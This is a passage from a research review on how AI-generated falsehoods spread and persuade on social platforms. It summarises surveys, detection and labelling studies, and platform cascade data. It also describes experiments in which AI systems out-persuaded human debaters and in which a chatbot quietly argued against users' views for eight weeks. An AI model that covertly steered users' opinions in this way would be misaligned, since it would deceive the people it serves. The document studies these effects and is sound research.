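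The game shows that bots can sway a vote, but it has no true answer, so it doesn't show that they can make people believe something false. The bots also only displayed a fixed voting intention, whereas a persona run by a language model could argue, adapt or tell stories.

*An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025), a more recent experiment with planted opinions, recruited a representative American sample. Participants chose between descriptions of ten inkblots, then chose again after receiving information from influencers under one of four conditions, which differed in how the influencers tried to sway them. Inkblots keep people's existing politics out of the results, but they have no correct description.

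To test AI-generated falsehoods and network structure together, an experiment would need to plant false claims written by a language model, on questions with known answers, and vary only the planted source's position in the network. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes similar experiments for future work, which would vary how centralised a network is and how persistently a seeded source pushes its view. Its model predicts that a majority becomes less reliable when many voters hear from the same hubs or the same sources that never change their view, even if each voter becomes better informed on average.

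### From the bag game to a feed

Players of the bag game had good conditions for careful reasoning. They knew how accurate the hints were, often had a map of the network, and earned money for being right. If people count repeated evidence twice under those conditions, they will probably also do it in a feed where they can't see who copied whom. The amount of double counting may differ, though, because Grimm and Mengel found that behaviour changes with how much people know about the network.

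The hints are the least realistic part. They are independent and usually right, so following the majority is a good rule and quick agreement is mostly a good sign, whereas a convincing fake video misleads many people in the same direction. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* comes closer to that situation because it uses questions that people tend to answer confidently and wrongly. Its groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. Most of the learning came from participants who had admitted to being undecided, and a convincing fake leaves few people undecided. The advantage of decentralised groups on calorie counts may therefore not extend to convincing fakes.

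Paying participants for accuracy also replaces the motives people have on a platform, where they may share a story for approval or to support their side. The parties in Stewart and colleagues' study make the experiment more like real politics, but a colour assigned for a few minutes isn't a political identity. The researchers also simulated large networks in which a fifth of the players preferred deadlock to losing, and the placement of links still predicted the vote.

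Participants in these experiments couldn't drop a contact or decide not to pass something on, so the experiments can't test the contagion models, or Azzimonti and Fernandes's finding that bots lose their audience when people stop listening to extreme views. In the bag game, players also got no new evidence after their first hint. Under averaging, a false source does the most damage in that situation, so the game may exaggerate the danger for claims that people can check.

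Larger communities are less likely to start with a wrong majority, but a larger audience doesn't reduce the risk from hubs. With hints that are right 70% of the time, a community of five starts with a wrong majority about 16% of the time, while a community of a hundred or more almost never does. Communities on a platform are often large, so independent mistakes should rarely leave a whole community with the wrong answer. The risk from three hubs stays at about 21.6% whether 40 people or 40 million watch them, if people weigh the hubs as heavily as the players in Valencia did.

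## Experiments on whether people believe and share AI-generated falsehoods

A network model needs the probability that a person believes an item and the probability that they share it. Modellers usually assume these figures, but survey experiments try to measure them by showing people items one at a time and asking for their reactions.

### True and false war news in 27 countries

In May and June 2025, Stefkovics and Gere surveyed 27,227 members of online panels in 27 European countries, about 1,000 in each (*Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, 2026). Each person read eight short news items about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Four came from human sources and four from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and two in each set were false. Nobody saw both versions of the same story, and people weren't told which items were AI-made. They rated how real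 each item seemed and how likely they were to share it on social media, both from 1 to 4.

| News items | Rated mostly or completely real | Willing to share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 57% | 34% |
| False | 34% | 26% |
| AI-made, true and false together | 47% | 31% |
| Human-made, true and false together | 44% | 29% |

People could partly tell true items from false ones, but it made almost no difference whether a human or GPT-4o had written them. Among false items, the average belief score was 2.12 for human-made ones and about 2.18 for AI-made ones, and the average sharing scores were 1.75 and about 1.77, respectively. Older people, people with more education and people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling true from false. None of these groups reacted very differently to AI-made news, and neither did people in countries that border Russia or Ukraine.

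Stefkovics and Gere gave GPT-4o the headline of an existing false story and asked for a short article and a picture to go with it, so the experiment compares two presentations of the same claim. A model that could choose its own claims, or test many versions, might mislead more people. The result suggests that AI-written news adds to the number of false items without making each one much more convincing.

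### Stated sharing and actual sharing

People said they would share about a quarter of the false items, but Stefkovics and Gere note that stated intentions differ from actual sharing, which also depends on how the platform ranks posts. If people did share at that rate and the feed showed each story to every contact, each share would lead to 2.6 more on a random graph with an average of 10 links per person, and almost everything would go viral. The researchers also asked people how real an item seemed just before asking whether they would share it, which may have made people more careful than they are in a feed.

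The ratios between false and true items are probably more reliable than the absolute levels. People were 60% as likely to judge false items real as true ones, and 76% as likely to be willing to share them, so belief dropped more than willingness to share. A model that uses one number for both would miss this difference.

Even the ratios are too rough for some purposes. Stated sharing was 7% higher for AI-made items (31% against 29%). In simple contagion, even that small a difference matters a great deal for stories already close to spreading widely, but a survey can't establish whether it exists in actual sharing.

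### Synthetic text, video and audio

Detection studies measure whether people can tell that an item is synthetic, not whether they believe its message. People mostly can't tell when text is synthetic. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news written by humans and by six language models, and found that people couldn't reliably distinguish the human-written news from the AI-generated news.

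People do a little better with video. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half were real, and the rest came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, all recent generators at the time. People classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In the queue model, a person's own impression of such a video would be a hint that is right 62.5% of the time. At that accuracy, a false story has about a 26% chance of starting a wrong cascade, compared with 15.5% when hints are right 70% of the time. The real risk may be higher, because the model assumes people's mistakes are independent.

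Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of participants got 45% right and were 62% certain on average, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and were 67% certain. Luck probably explains much of the gap in accuracy, since the test had only 18 clips. But the groups estimating calories became more accurate because their more accurate members changed their estimates less, and that can't happen if accurate people are barely more confident than the rest.

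Xue and colleagues also found that people whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share clips they took to be real, and less willing to share clips they took to be AI-generated. This is a correlation, and participants answered all the questions about a clip together, so it doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing. Participants said how likely they were to send the clip to family or friends, rather than post it publicly.

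How well people recognise AI-generated video also depends on how it was made. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge clips made with Veo 3 and two other tools, along with real footage. Participants mistook 36% of the real footage for AI. They recognised 79% of the clips that a tool had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a text description, so an average across all synthetic video would depend heavily on which clips the researchers chose.

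Detection results also go out of date quickly. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time, but identified AI voices as AI about 60% of the time. A year later, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reported that listeners couldn't tell AI speech from human speech, and that brief training changed their brain responses but not their answers. The two studies used different recordings, so comparing them doesn't show precisely how much AI voices have improved, but the 60% figure is no longer a reliable estimate of how well listeners detect them. The figures for video come from 2025 generators and probably overstate how well people can detect video from newer ones.

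Spotting a fake doesn't fully protect people from it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that deepfake videos (realistic fakes of people saying or doing things they didn't) still influenced viewers who had been told they were fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a two-country experiment in which people found deepfakes of politicians far less believable than genuine items, yet thought worse of the politicians afterwards. A fact-checker who measured only whether people believed the video's claims would miss this harm to the politician's reputation.

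### What AI labels do

Platforms can label synthetic content if people can't recognise it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with posts containing misleading AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11. As with the war news, sharing changed less than belief.

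*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos et al., 2026) tested labels on written policy arguments with 1,601 Americans. All participants read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on persuasion, on how accurate the message seemed or on willingness to share it, even though 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

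The two results may differ because an image persuades partly by appearing to record an event, and a label removes that support. Readers can judge an argument's reasons for themselves, so its persuasiveness depends less on who wrote it.

Labels can also do harm. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight health posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, four true and four false. Each post had a 50% chance of carrying a red label that identified it as AI-generated. The label made true posts less credible and false posts more credible.

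Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see a machine as objective, which helps false posts that sound factual, but also as cold and unaccountable, which hurts careful explanations. A simpler possibility is that the notice just made readers less sure of their judgement, which would move their ratings toward the middle of the scale. Lin and Zhang had selected true posts that people rated highly in a pilot study and false posts that people rated poorly, so this shift would make true posts lose credibility and false ones gain it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Its participants were also mostly under 40 and came from a country where attitudes to AI are relatively favourable, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

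A label on one item can also affect how people see others. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images but increased belief in false claims illustrated with human-made ones. People also became more sceptical of true claims that carried a labelled image. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling under EU law, cites several studies in which unlabelled misleading AI content gained credibility. This supports the concern, from the model of strategic sharing, that people may trust whatever a partial labelling scheme misses. *Unspectacular Feed* also reports that labels warning of misleading content discourage sharing more than labels that only mention AI, so warnings are probably the better choice for a platform that wants to stop falsehoods from spreading.

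### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change people's minds through conversation. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

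AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. After coaching from the AI system that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7 points.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. On a social platform, where replies tend to be short, an AI persona would lose much of this advantage in any one exchange, but it could still hold far more exchanges than a person.

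The experiments measured support for policies, and a person can come to support a policy without believing anything false. They still bear on misinformation, because the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also almost unable to tell when a partner was making inaccurate claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether people later believed the false claims they had read, so the 13 points don't estimate how often AI makes people believe a falsehood.

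The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. This is firmer evidence than a stated intention, but donating a few pence is quite different from sharing a story with friends.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

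### Eight weeks with a quiet persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the stubborn sources in the averaging models. They built an everyday chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

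The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

One problem was that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The message was also weak when it did appear, typically totaling 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users who, based on their earlier chats, were expected to have the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to have the fewest, but their views moved no further.

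In DeGroot averaging, a single source that never changes its view eventually brings everyone to that view, because people hear it in every round and nothing moves them back between rounds. Both assumptions look doubtful here. The quiet chatbot shifted people's views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale over eight weeks. If the average user started 2.5 points from the view it argued for, that closed 2% of the gap. If it kept closing 2% of the remaining gap every eight weeks, closing half of the original gap would take more than five years, even if none of the effect faded.

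But persuasion fades over time. In a side experiment on the same platform, users discussed social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. If quiet persuasion fades at that rate and every week adds the same amount, its effect would level off at about 0.05 standard deviations. The slower fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed would put the limit at about 0.11, still less than a third of the effect of one open conversation. These rough estimates assume a constant rate of fading. They support the versions of the averaging model that tie people to outside evidence or to their own first opinion, in which a weak source shifts opinions only up to a limit.

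The experiment doesn't directly rule out a slow build-up. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend, but a steady rise to 0.034 would add only about 0.004 a week, far too little for those surveys to detect. The evidence of fading is a better reason to doubt that a quiet source eventually prevails.

Velez and colleagues also studied individual users, not a network. A chatbot has to wait for a user to raise a suitable subject, whereas a persona on a social platform can post about it every day and may reach its followers more often. Its followers could also repeat the message to friends who never see the persona, which the experiment could not measure. But posting more often may make followers distrust the persona or stop following it. Even with so few mentions, users of the quiet chatbot rated it more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

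## Recorded sharing cascades and experiments on live platforms

Platform records show what people actually shared, rather than what they said in a survey they would share. The largest collections cover Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and Facebook in 2020 and early 2021, before convincing synthetic media became cheap to produce. People made most of the misinformation in these records, so the records show how misinformation spreads in general, not how AI-generated misinformation in particular spreads.

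### True and false stories on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, collected about 126,000 sharing cascades from 2006 to 2017. Around 3 million people had posted or retweeted them more than 4.5 million times. Six fact-checking organizations had rated the stories, and their verdicts agreed 95% to 98% of the time. The abstract calls the cascades "stories", but one story can start many cascades. If ten people tweet the same rumour separately and nobody retweets them, there are ten cascades of one post each.

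False stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones in every category, and the gap was widest for politics. True cascades rarely involved more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones involved between 1,000 and 100,000. No true cascade went more than 10 hops from the original tweet, but a few false ones went beyond 19. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to involve 1,500 people. All these figures count people who posted or retweeted the stories. Many more will have seen them, so the figures measure reach only indirectly.

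Hubs don't explain the difference, because the accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers, followed fewer people and tweeted less often than those that spread true ones. When Vosoughi and colleagues controlled for such features of the original tweeter, people were still about 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Bots sped up true and false stories equally, so the researchers attribute the gap to human choices. They suspect that people retweet false stories more because they are novel. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days and drew more surprised replies, but the researchers don't claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

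An advantage of 70% per step is enough to produce very large differences later on. In simple contagion, the expected number of posts ten generations from the start is R¹⁰, so a story with 1.7 times the R of another has about 200 times as many posts at that depth. (This is a rough illustration, because the 70% comes from a model of odds and not from a measurement of R.)

However, a larger share of true rumours than of false ones started over 1,000 separate cascades, so a true story that thousands of people post independently could reach more people in total than a false one with a single large cascade. The data cover only stories that fact-checkers investigated, which leaves out most ordinary news.

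Twitter made its ranked feed the default only in 2016, so for most of this period a story travelled mainly along follower links. On X, as Twitter is now called, about half of the posts in the "For You" feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

Big cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they are about. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore asked whether false stories have a distinctive way of spreading or just produce bigger cascades. The test is to compare only cascades of equal size, such as a false story and a true story that each reached 100 people, which is the example in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*

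As a made-up example of matching by size, suppose small cascades have 10 posts and an average depth of 2, and large ones have 1,000 posts and an average depth of 8, whether the story is true or false. If 1% of true cascades and 10% of false ones are large, the average depth is 2.06 for true stories and 2.6 for false ones. False stories seem to spread more deeply, even though true and false cascades of the same size have the same average depth. Pairing each true cascade with a false one of equal size removes the difference, leaving an average of 2.06 for both. If large false cascades instead had an average depth of 12, a difference would remain after matching.

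When Juul and Ugander compared Twitter cascades of equal size, the differences in shape between true and false stories almost disappeared. Cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed in shape at equal sizes, so the method can detect real differences. They conclude that true and false news probably spread by much the same mechanism and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

False stories don't depend unusually heavily on hubs or on long chains. Stanford Engineering reports that Ugander therefore thinks demoting hubs, or putting warnings on stories that have passed through a long chain of shares, would slow true and false news equally. He favours making people less likely to share false stories in particular, for example by prompting them to think about accuracy first.

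### A billion posts on Facebook

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) had much better data for *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*. They covered every post that American adults reshared at least once between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021, about 1.02 billion posts, and could see how many views each group of posts received. Only 1.2% of the posts (12.1 million) got 100 or more reshares, but they drew 54.5% of the views. About 114,000 of these widely reshared posts matched content that fact-checkers had rated false. One of them, a phone video claiming that poll workers were handing out marker pens to invalidate ballots, got 115,000 reshares.

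The results differ from Twitter's in several ways. The figures for size in the table cover posts with at least 100 reshares.

| | Twitter, 2006–2017 | Facebook, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers compared false posts with | Stories that fact-checkers rated true | All other reshared posts |
| Speed of false posts | Faster | Slower |
| Average size of false cascades | Larger | Smaller (682 reshares, against 919 for all posts) |
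| Shape at equal size | Nearly the same | False posts spread through longer chains |
| How researchers know who reshared from whom | Inference from timing and follower links | Recorded clicks on the reshare button |

The longer chains reflect who started them. Pages, which celebrities, news outlets and brands use, started more than half of large cascades, but ordinary users started 89% of the false ones. Pages had about 18,000 followers on average, with no limit, while users had about 500 friends and could have at most 5,000. A Page's post can therefore get thousands of reshares in one burst, while a user's post has to pass from friends to friends of friends. False posts gained fewer reshares at each step and took longer to grow.

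Pages still had more reach when they did post something false. Among false posts with at least 100 reshares, 10.6% of those from Pages got 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of those from users.

Facebook's rules are probably why misinformation spread through these long chains. If fact-checkers rated two of a Page's posts false within 90 days, Facebook showed its later posts to fewer people, and Groups got the same penalty after three. The penalty applied less to ordinary users. González-Bailón and colleagues regard this as the simplest explanation, though they can't test it because the rule didn't change during the study period. Facebook extended the penalty to users in 2021, so later data could show whether the long chains disappeared.

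The Twitter and Facebook results conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Fact-checkers rated only about 2,000 of the large Facebook cascades true, so the researchers had to compare false posts with everything else, including posts by celebrities with millions of followers. When they compared false posts with others of similar origin and topic, the false posts had larger cascades on average, as on Twitter.

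### When Facebook intervened

The number of large false cascades on Facebook fell by about 90% between July and the start of December 2020. Political cascades fell by about 70% and all cascades by about 30%. Daily views of large false cascades dropped from around 50 million in July to almost none just before the election on 3 November. They jumped the day after the election, declined again, and then rose in December, when the number of large false cascades grew about tenfold.

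González-Bailón and colleagues think the reach of false posts fell because Facebook was moderating more and more strictly, with emergency measures around election day that it withdrew in December. One of these, a "virality circuit breaker", was meant to stop misinformation from spreading rapidly. A loss of interest in politics is a less likely cause, since interest doesn't normally collapse just before a presidential election. The evidence for moderation is only its timing, as there was no comparison group and Meta, Facebook's owner, didn't give the academics the further details they asked for. If moderation was the main cause, one company changed the reach of false posts more than tenfold in a few months without changing who was friends with whom. In that case, the exposure network mattered far more than the network of friends.

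In 2020, apart from advertisements, Facebook's feed showed only posts from friends, Groups and Pages that the user was connected to. It has since moved toward recommending posts from strangers, as TikTok does. Meta also ended its US fact-checking programme in April 2025, which removed the ratings that both the penalties and the research relied on.

### Few people share most of it

González-Bailón and colleagues used a panel of volunteers to estimate how concentrated sharing was on Facebook. Less than 1% of users produced most of the content that fact-checkers rated false. They tended to be older and more conservative than other users. Millions of people saw what this group shared.

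Exposure is less concentrated than sharing, and how concentrated it is varies by platform. On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, according to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024). Exposure on Facebook in 2020 was more spread out. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people saw from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu reports its main figures in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026). These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. About 53 million Facebook accounts, 23% of the total, received nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%,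 it made up around 60% of the political and social content they saw from Pages and groups.

Fake accounts show the same inequality. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, studied 49 groups of accounts that Meta had removed for hiding who ran them. Some groups had political aims and others used politics to make money. Their posts were not necessarily false. Between June 2020 and February 2021, the groups reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of active American adults. Three groups accounted for over 70% of the people reached.

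Those three succeeded because real users reshared their posts. One was Rally Forge, a marketing firm that worked for the political group Turning Point USA and ran profiles of invented Americans. People with no connection to the firm reshared its posts millions of times. This supports a point from the contagion models, that an operator's personas achieve little unless real people pass on their messages. The number of accounts alone would therefore be a poor guide to how far an operation spreads.

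### Does low average exposure mean little harm?

Budak and colleagues argue that public debate greatly exaggerates how much misinformation people see. They point out that a large number of views can be a tiny share of the total. The 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the United States in early 2023 had 776 million views, but this was 0.04% of all views in that quarter. They also think that most exposure is concentrated among a small minority who already hold extreme views and look for such content. Counts of shares make the problem seem worse, because what people share differs from what they read. In one study they cite, fake-news sites received 7% of clicks on links publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

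The same total can also support the opposite conclusion, that a small share is still a large number of views. Facebook's total for that quarter comes to about 2 trillion views, so 1% of it is 20 billion. Budak and colleagues accept that small percentages can matter at this scale, and they recommend focusing on the most exposed people instead of the average user.

Rizoiu raises a more serious objection in his UTS article, arguing that "exposure was rare" refers only to exposure to sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught at least twice. For COVID-19 vaccines, unflagged misleading content, such as the headline about the doctor who died, had an estimated 46 times the total impact of everything the fact-checkers caught.

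In the Facebook records, only about 16,000 of the 114,000 large cascades that began with a false post came from sources labeled "untrustworthy", because the label applied to Pages, Groups and websites but not to individual users. Counting misinformation by source would therefore miss about 86% of the false cascades, though not necessarily 86% of the views, since users' posts usually had smaller audiences. It would also count some true stories as misinformation, because untrustworthy sources publish some true stories.

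The low average is good evidence that detected repeat offenders filled few people's feeds in 2020. It is weaker evidence about the total amount of misleading content, and 53 million accounts is arguably too many to call a fringe.

### Much of the observed tree is guesswork

To measure the shape of a cascade, researchers need to know who reshared a story from whom, but platforms often don't release that information. Twitter, Bluesky and several others credit every reshare to the original poster, even if the person resharing saw the story through someone else.

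Suppose Priya posts a story, and Omar, Rosa and Tariq reshare it in that order. The platform records all three as reshares of Priya's post, which gives a depth of 1. All three follow Priya, but Rosa also follows Omar, and Tariq follows Rosa. If researchers assume that people reshare from whichever contact posted most recently, the story went from Priya to Omar to Rosa to Tariq, and the depth is 3. If they assume that people reshare from the contact with the most followers, and that is Priya, the depth is 1 again. The data don't show which assumption is right.

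Vosoughi and colleagues inferred their cascade trees from timing and follower links, assuming that nobody reshares from an account they don't follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, tested how much such assumptions matter. They took over 40,000 of these cascades and rebuilt those with at least three posts, making 100 versions of each under each of nine settings. The settings varied the weight given to recent posts and to accounts with many followers.

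In cascades of about 100 posts or more, on average fewer than 20% of the links that appeared in either a new version or the original reconstruction appeared in both. DeVerna and colleagues also compared the overall shape of the trees produced by ten methods, using depth, breadth and structural virality, and found statistically significant differences in 122 of the 135 comparisons.

The choice of method also changes which accounts seem influential. DeVerna and colleagues ranked accounts by how many reshares they caused, first using each platform's data as supplied and then using rebuilt cascades. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.19 to 0.33 on Twitter and 0.45 to 0.61 on Bluesky, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Under one setting, the top 5% of Twitter accounts in the two rankings overlapped by only about 10%. Lists of "superspreaders" based on the platform's data give too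 much credit to original posters and too little to the people whose reshares spread the posts further.

These problems don't affect the Twitter finding that false stories have larger cascades, because the number of retweets doesn't depend on who got the story from whom. The finding that false stories spread deeper is less certain. So is the finding that true and false cascades of equal size have the same shape, since errors in rebuilding the trees could have hidden a real difference.

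Facebook's recorded clicks avoid most of this guesswork, but they don't capture people who copy and paste a post. They also show only which friend's post someone clicked on, even if that person had seen the same story from five others. That would hide complex contagion, in which the earlier exposures also matter. For privacy reasons, González-Bailón and colleagues had no access to the network of friendships. They could see each story's tree of shares, but they couldn't tell whether the heaviest sharers were in the middle of the network or at its edge.

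### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Even a perfect record of sharing would reveal little about what people believe, because many people share things they haven't read. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues analyzed over 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had forwarded around 75% of links without clicking on them. Shares indicate reach better than belief. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) found that shares reliably predicted views for 130,448 widely circulated links from 2017 to 2022.

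To find out how exposure affects belief, researchers have to change what people see. Meta and outside academics did this in a series of trials around the 2020 US election. Volunteers agreed to randomly assigned changes to their feeds, typically for three months, and answered surveys about their views.

*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that removed every reshared post from some people's Facebook feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 23,377 people that lowered the ranking of posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts from untrustworthy sources for half of nearly 16,000 people on Facebook and Instagram. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*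 (Iyer, 2023) summarizes the results of another trial, which showed people the newest posts first instead of ranking them.

| Change to the Facebook feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on beliefs and attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| No reshares | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in political attitudes or in how accurate people thought various claims were, but less knowledge of the news among participants |
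| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | These fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of views, and content from repeat offenders fell from 0.76% to 0.55% | No measurable change in eight outcomes, including belief in false claims |
| No posts from untrustworthy sources | Exposure to these sources fell by about 70% | No measurable change in ten outcomes, including belief in false claims |
| Newest posts first | The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds | No significant change in polarization or political knowledge |

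All four changes clearly affected exposure, but none had a detectable effect on false beliefs or polarization. Removing reshares also had a downside, because reshares carry real news as well as misinformation.

The trial by Nyhan and colleagues is the closest to a test of homophily. Among all American users, the median person got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources, and only 20.6% of people got more than three-quarters of it from them, so most feeds leaned toward like-minded sources but still included others. When the researchers reduced like-minded content, more of the replacement came from neutral sources than from opposing ones, and people became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. The trial could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more in its main outcomes. But it removed only about 0.6 posts a day from misinformation repeat offenders,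 so it was a weak test of misinformation.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested misinformation more directly, but the change in exposure was still small. They removed about three of the 250 posts that a participant saw on Facebook each day, or roughly 270 posts over three months. Suppose each of those posts would have changed one mind in 10,000. Across 8,000 people, that is about 216 changed minds, spread over many different claims. A survey covering a handful of claims would miss nearly all of them. This can't fully explain the lack of a measurable effect, because the most exposed participants didn't change measurably either, although the estimates for them are less precise.

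Emergency moderation also complicates the comparison, because Meta introduced 63 temporary measures around the election that made the control groups' feeds cleaner than usual. Rizoiu cites an estimate that the measures cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by around 24%. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* argues that in the trial that showed the newest posts first, the ranked feed looked better than the time-ordered one partly because Facebook was temporarily suppressing misinformation in the ranked feed.

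Other evidence points to small effects on general attitudes. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* found no substantial link between how much Americans used social media and how well they told true claims from false ones. This held for both self-reported and recorded behaviour. *“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* suggests that false news may convince people of the particular claim it makes while doing little to change their wider political views. Most of the outcomes in the 2020 trials were of the wider kind.

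More recent work suggests that what people see on a platform can change specific beliefs. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, ran 48 field quasi-experiments with Instagram advertisements that gave verified facts to people who don't follow the news. The advertisements, on topics including climate change, vaccines and elections, made people's beliefs more accurate. Adding facts may have worked where removing falsehoods didn't because each advertisement made a specific point to people who had heard little about the subject.

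### Effects that spread beyond one user

Each trial changed the feeds of a tiny fraction of Facebook's 231 million adult users in the United States. Participants who saw no reshares could still hear the same stories from friends whose feeds hadn't changed. If the averaging models are even roughly right, those conversations would have hidden part of the effect.

Effects on reach would also be larger if a platform made the change for everybody. Suppose hiding 30% of reshares from all users lowered R for a false story from 0.9 to 0.63. The average cascade would shrink from 10 posts to 2.7, a drop of 73%. A trial that changed only the volunteers' feeds would show only the 30% drop in those feeds, because almost everyone else would keep passing the story on as before.

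Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, adds that rankings influence people who post as well as people who read. If a feed rewards outrage, people who want an audience learn to write outraged posts, which changes the posts available to everyone, including users in a control group. A trial that compares individual users can't detect this effect. Detecting it would require comparing whole communities or countries with different feeds, which none of the 2020 trials did.

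The trials therefore support the conclusion that removing a modest amount of detected misinformation from one adult's feed for three months, during an election already saturated with news, does little to change that person's beliefs. They don't show what would happen if misinformation became much more common for everyone. Rizoiu notes that the researchers think exposure "could increase considerably" now that Meta has ended fact-checking in the United States.

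### Community Notes

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system X already used. Volunteers write a short correction to a post, and the platform displays it once enough contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, which takes time.

According to Rizoiu's article, a note reduces resharing once it appears, but it typically appears after the post has gone viral. This delay can limit the note's effect more than any weakness in the note itself. A note that halves later resharing would prevent 40% of all reshares if it arrived a fifth of the way through a post's spread, but only 10% if it arrived four-fifths of the way through.

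How late a note can still limit sharing depends on the post. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* found that false cascades on Twitter lasted about 150 hours on average, compared with 72 hours for true ones, so there is often still sharing to prevent after the first day. But the Facebook posts that got at least 100 reshares grew most in their first 24 hours, though about two-thirds of them kept growing for a week or more.

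Lower resharing also doesn't mean that people's beliefs were corrected. People who saw the post before the note appeared won't see the correction unless they come across the post again, and when a note appears late, they are most of the audience. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, judged Community Notes inadequate as a replacement for fact-checking.

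## AI-generated falsehoods observed on platforms

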